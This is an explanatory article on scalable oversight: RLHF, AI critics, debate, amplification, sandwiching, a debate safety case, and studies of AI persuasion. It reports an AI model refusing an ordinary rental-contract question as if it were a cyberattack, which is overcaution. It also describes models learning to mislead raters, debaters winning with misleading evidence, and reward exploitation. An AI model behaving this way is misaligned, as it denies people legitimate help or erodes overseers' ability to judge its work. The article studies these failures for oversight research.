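# AI-assisted human overseers: how scalable oversight depends on their being led toward the truth

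## What an AI-assisted human overseer is

An AI-assisted human overseer is a person who judges the work of an AI system with help from AI. The work might be an answer to a question, a piece of software, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take. Developers use the person's verdict to train the system, to measure how good it is, or to decide whether to allow the action. Researchers often call this person the judge, or the rater when the job is to score many outputs. Some of the literature uses the term "amplified human". In some experiments, a language model stands in for the person.

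Developers increasingly use AI raters as well as human ones. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that developers still use human judgements to train and check the AI raters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied a small, ordinary case of the job, in which a rater decides whether one sentence of a chatbot's answer to a user is factually accurate. Suppose the sentence is that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It claims both that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs in a day. In the sample that the researchers print, an adult needs 40 milligrams a day, and a US government database lists 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams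 of strawberries. However, a scientific article on berries describes the content as highly variable, with a range of 5 to 50. The sentence is right if the content is at the top of that range, but at the bottom, 100 grams supply only an eighth of the daily need, and the rater has to judge whether that is significant.

### How a verdict becomes training

The usual way to train a model's behaviour on overseers' verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text.

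1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer.
4. The first model writes a great many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that its scores go up.

Raters only have to recognise a good answer, which is usually easier than writing one, so the method can be used on more tasks than copying human examples can. But it works only where raters can recognise good answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful. A rater with half a minute for the strawberry sentence may judge it by its confident tone or by the length of the answer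 around it, and the reward model then learns to reward tone and length. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe a documented bias of reward models toward longer answers, and suspect that tired or unmotivated raters make it worse by assuming that longer is better.

More time helps with some of this, but people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Some tasks are also too big for any one person to take in. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) mentions economic policy and the security of a large computer network, and calls such work "beyond human scale". One could wait some years to see how the economy did, but a model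 would learn very slowly from such feedback.

### Scalable oversight, or amplified oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI work correctly when the work exceeds what an unaided person can check. The term is ten years old, and its emphasis has shifted from the overseer's limited time to the overseer's limited ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains it with an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge the robot well by inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than its overseers at most of the skills a task requires.

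Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote, "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over a large number of inputs. That is rather close to what the term meant in 2016. "Amplified" emphasises the person whose judgement the AI extends. Shah and colleagues set the standard that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page from the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the working idea more modestly, as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable.

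It is unclear how much of this developers use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. The answer depends heavily on which methods count as scalable oversight. Shi and colleagues include Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of rules and an AI does the criticising and revising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable oversight despite systematic human error as an open research problem.

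### What the human sees and decides

In the simplest arrangement, called rater assistance, an AI shows the rater information about the output, and the rater still gives the verdict. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, the help appeared in a blue box above the sentence, under a warning that it could be misleading. The fullest version split the strawberry sentence into its two claims, summarised the evidence on each, predicted the verdict "Accurate" with 95% confidence, and listed the supporting quotations and web searches. The rater then marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. The researchers could also show less, for instance only the searches and quotations, and leave the conclusion to the rater. What the box includes affects how readily raters accept the assistant's mistakes.

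An AI critic has the narrower job of pointing out possible flaws, and the person decides whether they are real. Shah and colleagues imagine a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a critic picks out a few suspect lines, a person can judge those lines quickly. For the strawberry sentence, a critic might remark only that one source puts the vitamin C as low as 5 milligrams, and the rater would have to decide whether that is enough to reject the sentence.

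Shi and colleagues tried two newer forms of assistance. In one, the AI offers up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the rater selects one. In the other, the AI divides the judgement into subtasks and fills in the ones it has high confidence in. The rater is meant to do the rest, but on one dataset the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

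Critics make mistakes too, and a rater may be no better at judging the criticism than at judging the sentence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, therefore proposed letting a second AI reply. Two AIs see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In the strawberry example, one debater cites the 58.8 milligrams and the other cites the 5. The first replies that 5 is the bottom of a range whose midpoint still covers about two-thirds of a day's need. The judge only has to decide whether that last reply holds, without looking anything up.

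The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Michael and colleagues assign the debaters opposing answers, one right and one wrong, which makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure.

Irving and colleagues argue by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, that a short debate can settle a question too big for the judge alone. Suppose H(q) is the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question q. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions that H(q) gets right. If an AI supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)", which is roughly the position of a rater in RLHF. With an opponent, the form becomes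 "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y)", so the argument has to survive the best possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then perfect debaters and a judge with only polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

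For example, one debater states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. They keep dividing the disputed half this way until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge does a little addition and checks that one number. Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, and it leaves open how closely a human judge resembles H.

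To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need a version without one. Michael and colleagues use consultancy, in which the judge sees the question and the same two possible answers but talks with only one expert, the consultant. The consultant argues for a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong half the time. A consultant assigned to call the strawberry sentence inaccurate would quote the 5 milligrams and leave out the government database. The judge can ask questions, but the consultant has no reason to bring up the 58.8. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, which also pairs one person with one possibly unreliable expert. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary RLHF because an RLHF model may well be right more than half the time.

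In both debate and consultancy, judges decide when to stop and then state a probability for each answer. Their score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges therefore do best by reporting what they believe and stopping once another round would teach them little.

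In amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, the human breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI, and combines the answers instead of judging a contest. The subquestions might be how much vitamin C 100 grams of strawberries contain, how much an adult needs, and how many strawberries people eat at once. The human has to decide what to ask and what the short answers add up to. At the start, the copies answer at random and the human does all the work. The AI then learns to predict the final answers that the human and the copies reach together. This makes it a slightly better helper in the next round, so the team can manage slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

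This scheme gives the AI no outside score for its answers. The goal is implicit in the questions the human asks and how the human combines the answers, so the scheme depends on whether people can break real problems up well. The 2018 experiments could not show whether they can, because they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human and covered only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

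### Sandwiching

Researchers can check whether the assisted person reached the right verdict only if they know that verdict themselves, but these methods exist for cases where nobody does. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people and less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model using the method under test. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

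Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It had absorbed far more information about illness than the average Reddit user, but tended to answer like one. Bowman and colleagues turn this into a challenge in which a group of non-clinicians try to get only appropriate advice from such a model, without consulting doctors or medical books. If they fail, medical experts catch the failure, and the researchers change the method and try again. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to catch mistakes.

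Few experiments follow the full procedure. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. On one task, they made their participants non-experts by allowing them five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and had people play the expert debaters. Ordinary workers from the recruitment site Prolific rated the sentences that Jain and colleagues used, and the right answer was the majority view of three people with special training in fact-checking. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which non-experts guide a model through the plan for a website by making many small choices, but in most of their runs a language model played the non-expert.

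These shortcuts limit what a result can tell us about much stronger AI. Shah and colleagues note that hiding a story from judges doesn't weaken their reasoning, whereas future systems may also reason better than their judges and be more persuasive. One commenter on Cotra's post thought there was already discouraging evidence from business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know what the owners want. They have faced the same problem for centuries, and the commenter would still expect an owner who knows the law to get a much better contract. The experiments also need expert answers to grade against, and Jain and colleagues expect good enough answers to become harder to collect as models improve. For some questions, such as moral ones, they think there may be no good way to get them even now.

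## Why the overseer must be led toward the truth

Computers can check some AI work automatically, by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. For everything else, training can reflect the truth only as far as whoever judges the work recognizes it. If raters approve an answer, whether it is right or only looks right, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and the model in training writes more of them.

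AI help has to change what raters approve to be useful, but it can make their approval either more or less accurate. A box with a tidy summary and a confidence of 95% makes a true sentence about strawberries easier to accept, and it may do the same for a false one. If approval of wrong answers rises as much as approval of right ones, the model's incentive to be right stays the same, and more of its wrong answers earn a reward. If approval of wrong answers rises by more, the incentive is weaker than it was without help. The assistance therefore has to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether it does depends on the people as much as on the AI.

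An AI can mislead its overseers without setting out to deceive them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, distinguish misleading behaviour from intentional deception, and note that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. Suppose a model with no plan to fool its raters sometimes explains a wrong answer clumsily and sometimes smoothly. Raters catch the clumsy version more often, so training reinforces the smooth one. After enough rounds, the model explains its wrong answers smoothly.

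*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, and a company could then unknowingly deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues trace the risk to "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and where human judgement is systematically flawed.

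### A worked example

A made-up example shows how this can go unnoticed. Without help, an overseer approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With help, those rates rise to 95% and 70%. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer approves. A verdict is accurate if the overseer approves a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
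| Right answers approved | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers approved (false approval rate) | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are right | 78% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 70% | 62.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong, if 90% are right | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong, if 50% are right | 33.3% | 42.4% |

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Without help, the overseer approves 720 of the right answers and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 780 accurate verdicts. With help, the overseer approves 855 of the right answers and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, for a total of 885. Researchers who reported only accuracy would call this a success, even though the overseer now approves 70 wrong answers instead of 40.

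If only 500 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same help lowers the number of accurate verdicts from 700 to 625. The gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones only when more than two-thirds of the answers are right. A developer could test the help on tasks that the model mostly gets right, find that accuracy improves, and then use it on harder tasks where the model is right half the time. The help would then lower accuracy, even though neither the assistant nor the overseer had changed.

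The less favorable figure is the one that matters for training. Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers, and they can teach the model to prefer right answers only when one is right and the other wrong. Suppose a rater picks whichever answer they would approve, and tosses a coin if they would approve both or neither. If the verdicts on the two answers are independent, the rater picks the right answer in such a pair 70% of the time without help and 62.5% of the time with it. These rates don't depend on how common right answers are overall.

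The help in this example has some use. When half the answers are right, 75% of the answers the unaided overseer rejects are wrong, and help raises this to 86%. A developer who mainly worried about throwing away good work might be glad of the help, but one who worried about accepting wrong work should not be. The second developer also could not tell from average accuracy alone which situation they were in.

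### Random and systematic error

Overseers make mistakes with or without help, and training can tolerate many of them. Random errors do less harm because they average out over many judgements. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case, so collecting more judgements reinforces them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In his view, a system that learns faithfully from their ratings also learns these errors, because to predict best what people will approve, it must also predict when they will approve something bad.

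One reply is that biased human ratings might make an AI only slightly worse, because neural networks learn well from very noisy labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even if its training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. Spread across ten digits, the random labels add about two to each, so the correct digit gets about three labels and each of the others gets about two. With enough examples, the network can pick up that small difference.

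The experiment supports the reply only when errors are scattered across different wrong labels. The network succeeds because the correct label is still the most common one. If most labellers mistook a seven with a bar through it for a four, the network would learn to label barred sevens as fours, and extra labels from the same people would make it more certain. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention, is a similar result about voting. If 101 people judge a question independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

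The reply is partly right, since a network that misreads barred sevens still reads the other digits correctly. A systematic error in the labels therefore need not affect everything the network does. Whether the damage stays local depends partly on what the network learns from the ratings. In 2015 Paul Christiano described two systems for labelling videos. One predicts the label that a person would give, while the other learns how descriptions correspond to videos, roughly as a person does. If a video showed a written offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first system might well answer "apple", because a person might, but there is no reason to expect that answer from the second.

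Yudkowsky claims, in effect, that training on ratings tends to produce the first kind of system. Language models learn most of what they know from ordinary text before any rater sees their answers, which might favour the second kind, but that text also contains a great deal about how people go wrong. The digits experiment can't settle the matter, partly because a handwritten seven stays the same however it is labelled, while training shifts a model's answers toward whatever raters reward, including errors they don't notice.

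Overseers' mistakes are likely to follow patterns. Raters who mistake length for quality do so repeatedly. People also tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. An assistant can add another pattern. If a thousand raters read the same misleading summary, their mistakes are no longer independent, and asking another thousand won't help.

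### Persuasion that depends on the truth

All assistance that works is persuasive in some sense, since it changes people's minds. One way to tell good assistance from bad is to ask whether the same technique would have worked as well for the opposite answer.

A critic who points to a clause in a contract gives the judge fairly good evidence, because the judge can read the clause and the critic can't point to one that isn't there. Confident prose is poor evidence, because a model can write confidently about anything. A high confidence figure is also poor evidence, unless the figure tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

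Even true statements can mislead an overseer. In the strawberry example, the figures of 58.8 milligrams and 5 milligrams both come from real sources. An assistant arguing for either verdict could find an accurate quotation to support it. Knowing how the two figures fit together would help the rater, and only one account of that is correct.

In the worked example, an overseer without help approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so an approval doubles the odds that an answer is right. With help, the overseer approves 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.36. If the help led the overseer to approve every answer, right or wrong, an approval would carry no information.

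### Irving and Askell on human judges

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper to persuade social scientists to work on AI safety. Most of it is about debate, and whether giving true and useful answers is the most convincing way to argue before a human judge. They thought this would depend on the judge, and that only experiments on people could establish it.

In the hopeful case for debate, the judge could not have come up with an argument but can follow it once someone else has made it. Such a judge may know how to check a fact without knowing which fact to check, and an honest debater can say where to look. A judge with a bias may drop it when a debater points it out. In these cases the judge reaches better answers than they could alone.

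A judge in a debate may accept misleading evidence because it fits what they already think, and then dismiss the argument that shows why the evidence is bad. The best strategy before such a judge is to supply more misleading evidence. Debate then makes the judge's verdicts worse, and a debater that has learned only to win will behave badly.

Irving and Askell therefore suggest that debate may help judges above a certain threshold of ability and magnify the weaknesses of judges below it. They call this only an intuition. There could be a wide region between the judges who benefit and those who are harmed, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above the threshold.

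Irving and Askell want to know whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* strategy is honest. Counting how often honest debaters win isn't enough to test this. If researchers pick debaters at random, honest ones may win simply because few people are practised liars, and debaters with more practice might learn to lie successfully. Researchers can train the debaters and keep those who win most often, but some doubt will remain about whether a better dishonest strategy exists. Using experts as debaters makes the problem worse in one respect, because a physicist or a biologist may have spent a whole career learning to explain what is true and have little idea how to build a coherent false account.

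### "Good human input" in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case for an AI that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

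UK AISI lists conditions for debate to reward the correct behaviour. The debaters must not hold back strategies that would earn them a high reward, such as a strong counterargument they would rather people did not hear. The protocol must stop debaters from winning with long, wrong arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Debate also needs "good human input", meaning that people, or a model that simulates them, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions they judge.

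Since nobody can check the AI's answers against the truth, UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M. A debate follows one path through a tree of possible arguments and replies. M would write out the whole tree and rely on a judge, human or simulated, to rule on the end of every branch. This would be far too much work, but skilled debaters can foresee how most branches would turn out, so a single debate between them should give roughly the same answer as M.

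Even a perfect debate protocol would therefore only match M. If the judges at the ends of the branches share a mistake, M reaches a wrong answer and debate reproduces it more efficiently. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training and worries only about systematic ones. The sketch needs a limit on how far people's judgements systematically depart from reality, and another on how far the simulated judge departs from the people.

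UK AISI suggests running trial debates to gather evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but the result might not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, they could look for known biases but would miss undiscovered ones. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable, which UK AISI leaves open.

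M can fail even if every ruling is correct. In one branch, "the model is safe" might mean that it passed the company's tests, and in another that it will not hurt anyone. Two judges who each see one branch could both rule correctly even though the whole argument is invalid. Some protocols guard against this by penalising inconsistency between claims, but the one UK AISI had in mind for the sketch does not.

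A poor judge also undermines the other conditions. UK AISI points out that if the reward is bad, more thorough exploration by the debaters doesn't necessarily lead to better results. They may find more ways to exploit the reward.

The sketch limits the harm from human mistakes by choosing a modest use. The research questions exclude value judgements, and UK AISI expects people to have fewer systematic biases about technical questions like these. The setting is also meant to be one where a few mistakes do little harm. But because nobody knows where the judges will go wrong, UK AISI assumes that each remaining mistake has the worst possible outcome. It expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure, and concludes that the argument as a whole "isn't that strong with current techniques". A related post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks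 at arguments that still hold when a small fraction of human judgements are wrong.

### Are lies harder to defend than to refute?

If lying in a debate is harder than exposing a lie, an opponent will lower the overseer's approval of wrong answers more than of right ones, and the overseer will be led toward the truth without needing to be especially wise. There is some reason to think lying is harder, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent with any fact the overseer might check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction.

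Irving and Askell built a small game that shows the honest side's advantage. Two players see a photograph of a dog or a cat that the judge cannot see. One player tells the truth about it and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to show where things are, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each player may reveal a single pixel, the only information in the game that cannot be a lie. In one example, the honest player points out a floppy ear, and the liar says it is the pointed ear of a cat behind some bricks. The honest player replies that an ear behind the bricks would have an edge at a certain spot, but the whole rectangle there is one colour. The liar resigns. In informal play, the honest side won most of the time, although the judge could check almost nothing directly.

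Irving and Askell were cautious about this result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can just look, while a human liar has to invent details quickly. An AI might do that easily. Some of the honest side's success could therefore come from people being awkward liars, and that part would not be evidence about AI debaters.

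The advantage also depends on the judge having something to check. Irving and Askell imagine a debate over a coin toss that both debaters saw and the judge did not. One says heads, the other says tails, and neither can add anything that the other cannot match, so lying is no harder than telling the truth. Most real questions are easier to check than the coin toss but harder than the photograph, and a judge may not know how hard a particular question is to check.

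The opponent must also be able to find a refutation that the judge will accept. A biased judge may reject a sound one. Or the opponent may not find one, because a model can be much better at supplying evidence for a claim than at finding evidence against it. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this asymmetry means the true side may not have an advantage, even in theory. He thinks the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, including amplification and Constitutional AI.

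So the claim that lies are harder to defend holds only in some games, and it can't serve as a general reason to trust an assisted overseer. It does suggest looking for protocols that narrow disputes to something a person can check.

### Would an honest assistant be enough?

Another answer is to make the assistant honest, so that it tells the overseer only what it believes. This would certainly help. Suppose an honest assistant judges right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time, and the overseer always follows its advice. The overseer then approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which is far better than the overseer in the worked example does at telling them apart, with or without help.

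This assumes that the assistant is no more likely to err on the model's wrong answers than on its right ones. Developers may well use a copy of the same model as the assistant, or a model trained on much the same data. If both models have learned the same mistake, the assistant will endorse the answers that most need catching, and the false approval rate on those answers could approach 100% without any dishonesty. Shared errors are also a problem when an overseer must combine many pieces of evidence, because ten experiments that rest on one faulty assumption may look like ten independent confirmations. The blog version of the Bowkis paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that existing protocols, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

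An honest assistant can also be right and still fail to convince the overseer. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science before judges who did not know the subject. One was about whether two classes of computational problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The judge in the room misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was honest. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected what Irving and Askell call an easy misunderstanding. In a second debate, they fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout, a simple change that did not involve making anyone more honest.

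Developers also need a way to make the assistant honest in the first place. If they train it on human approval, they need overseers who can tell honest help from help that only sounds honest, which is the kind of judgment the assistant was supposed to help with. Irving described this to 80,000 Hours as a problem of order. Weaker models come first and have to help train the stronger ones. If a perfect superintelligent model already existed, it could supervise the training of all its predecessors and things would go fine.

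Developers could train an assistant to be honest on questions that people can check and hope the honesty carries over to questions they can't. Irving distrusts this approach, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that much more capable models would surely not make that mistake. Irving replied that a current Claude model had refused an ordinary question about his rental contract as though it were a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation may improve as models do, but does not think anyone should count on it as much as AI companies now do. The two anecdotes show that good behaviour on one kind of task has not guaranteed it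 on another, but they are weak evidence about honest assistants because they concern harmfulness and caution rather than honesty.

### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving argued the matter in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, using the height of a raised hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI much smarter than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

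Irving disagrees even though he is not confident in today's methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any scalable oversight method in use would keep working as models become superintelligent. He thinks the AI companies' mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could work, but calls it "very dicey". He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. It plans to use theory and small experiments to find out which methods break, and to share the results with the companies before they depend on those methods.

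Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, is also unsure. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

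## How far AI can talk people into beliefs

An assisted overseer reads arguments that an AI has written, so it matters how persuasive those arguments are and whether true ones persuade people more than false ones. Most of the evidence comes from research on political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

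### AI against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

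The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to world champions. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten stances that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

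| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among participants who opposed the stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none of these effects exceeded the AI average.

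Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the humans catch up. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the AI's results across experiments.)

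In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. This result is separate evidence from the experiments on opinions, because changing opinions and changing behaviour seem to work differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that talking to an AI made people up to 20 points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. An overseer's verdict mostly expresses a belief and, unlike a donation, costs nothing, so the experiments on opinions are probably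 the better guide to oversight.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### More claims in less time

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about as long as a debater and keep their replies about as short. With these limits, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and 4.2 points worse than the same models without them.

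The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%. Coached debaters still made fewer than five, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers raise the possibility that long, instant replies leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

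Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Unlike an overseer, though, the participants had no particular reason to check the claims.

### Persuasive models and accuracy

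The same group had already studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK took part in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers then used another model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and on a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

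The checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

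One of these tests resembles training on human approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. With open models, this selection made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered its share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

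The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of reliable claims and adds less reliable ones. If so, a model could be both persuasive and accurate, and there are some signs of this. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with the same training, and training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. Some of the newer models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

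### Outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for AI's influence on the US midterm elections and found very little, though one might expect more if AI can out-argue world champions. A few campaigns had chatbots text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The reply rate is better evidence of weak persuasion than the polling error, which could have many causes, and advertisements don't show how well AI persuades people in conversation.

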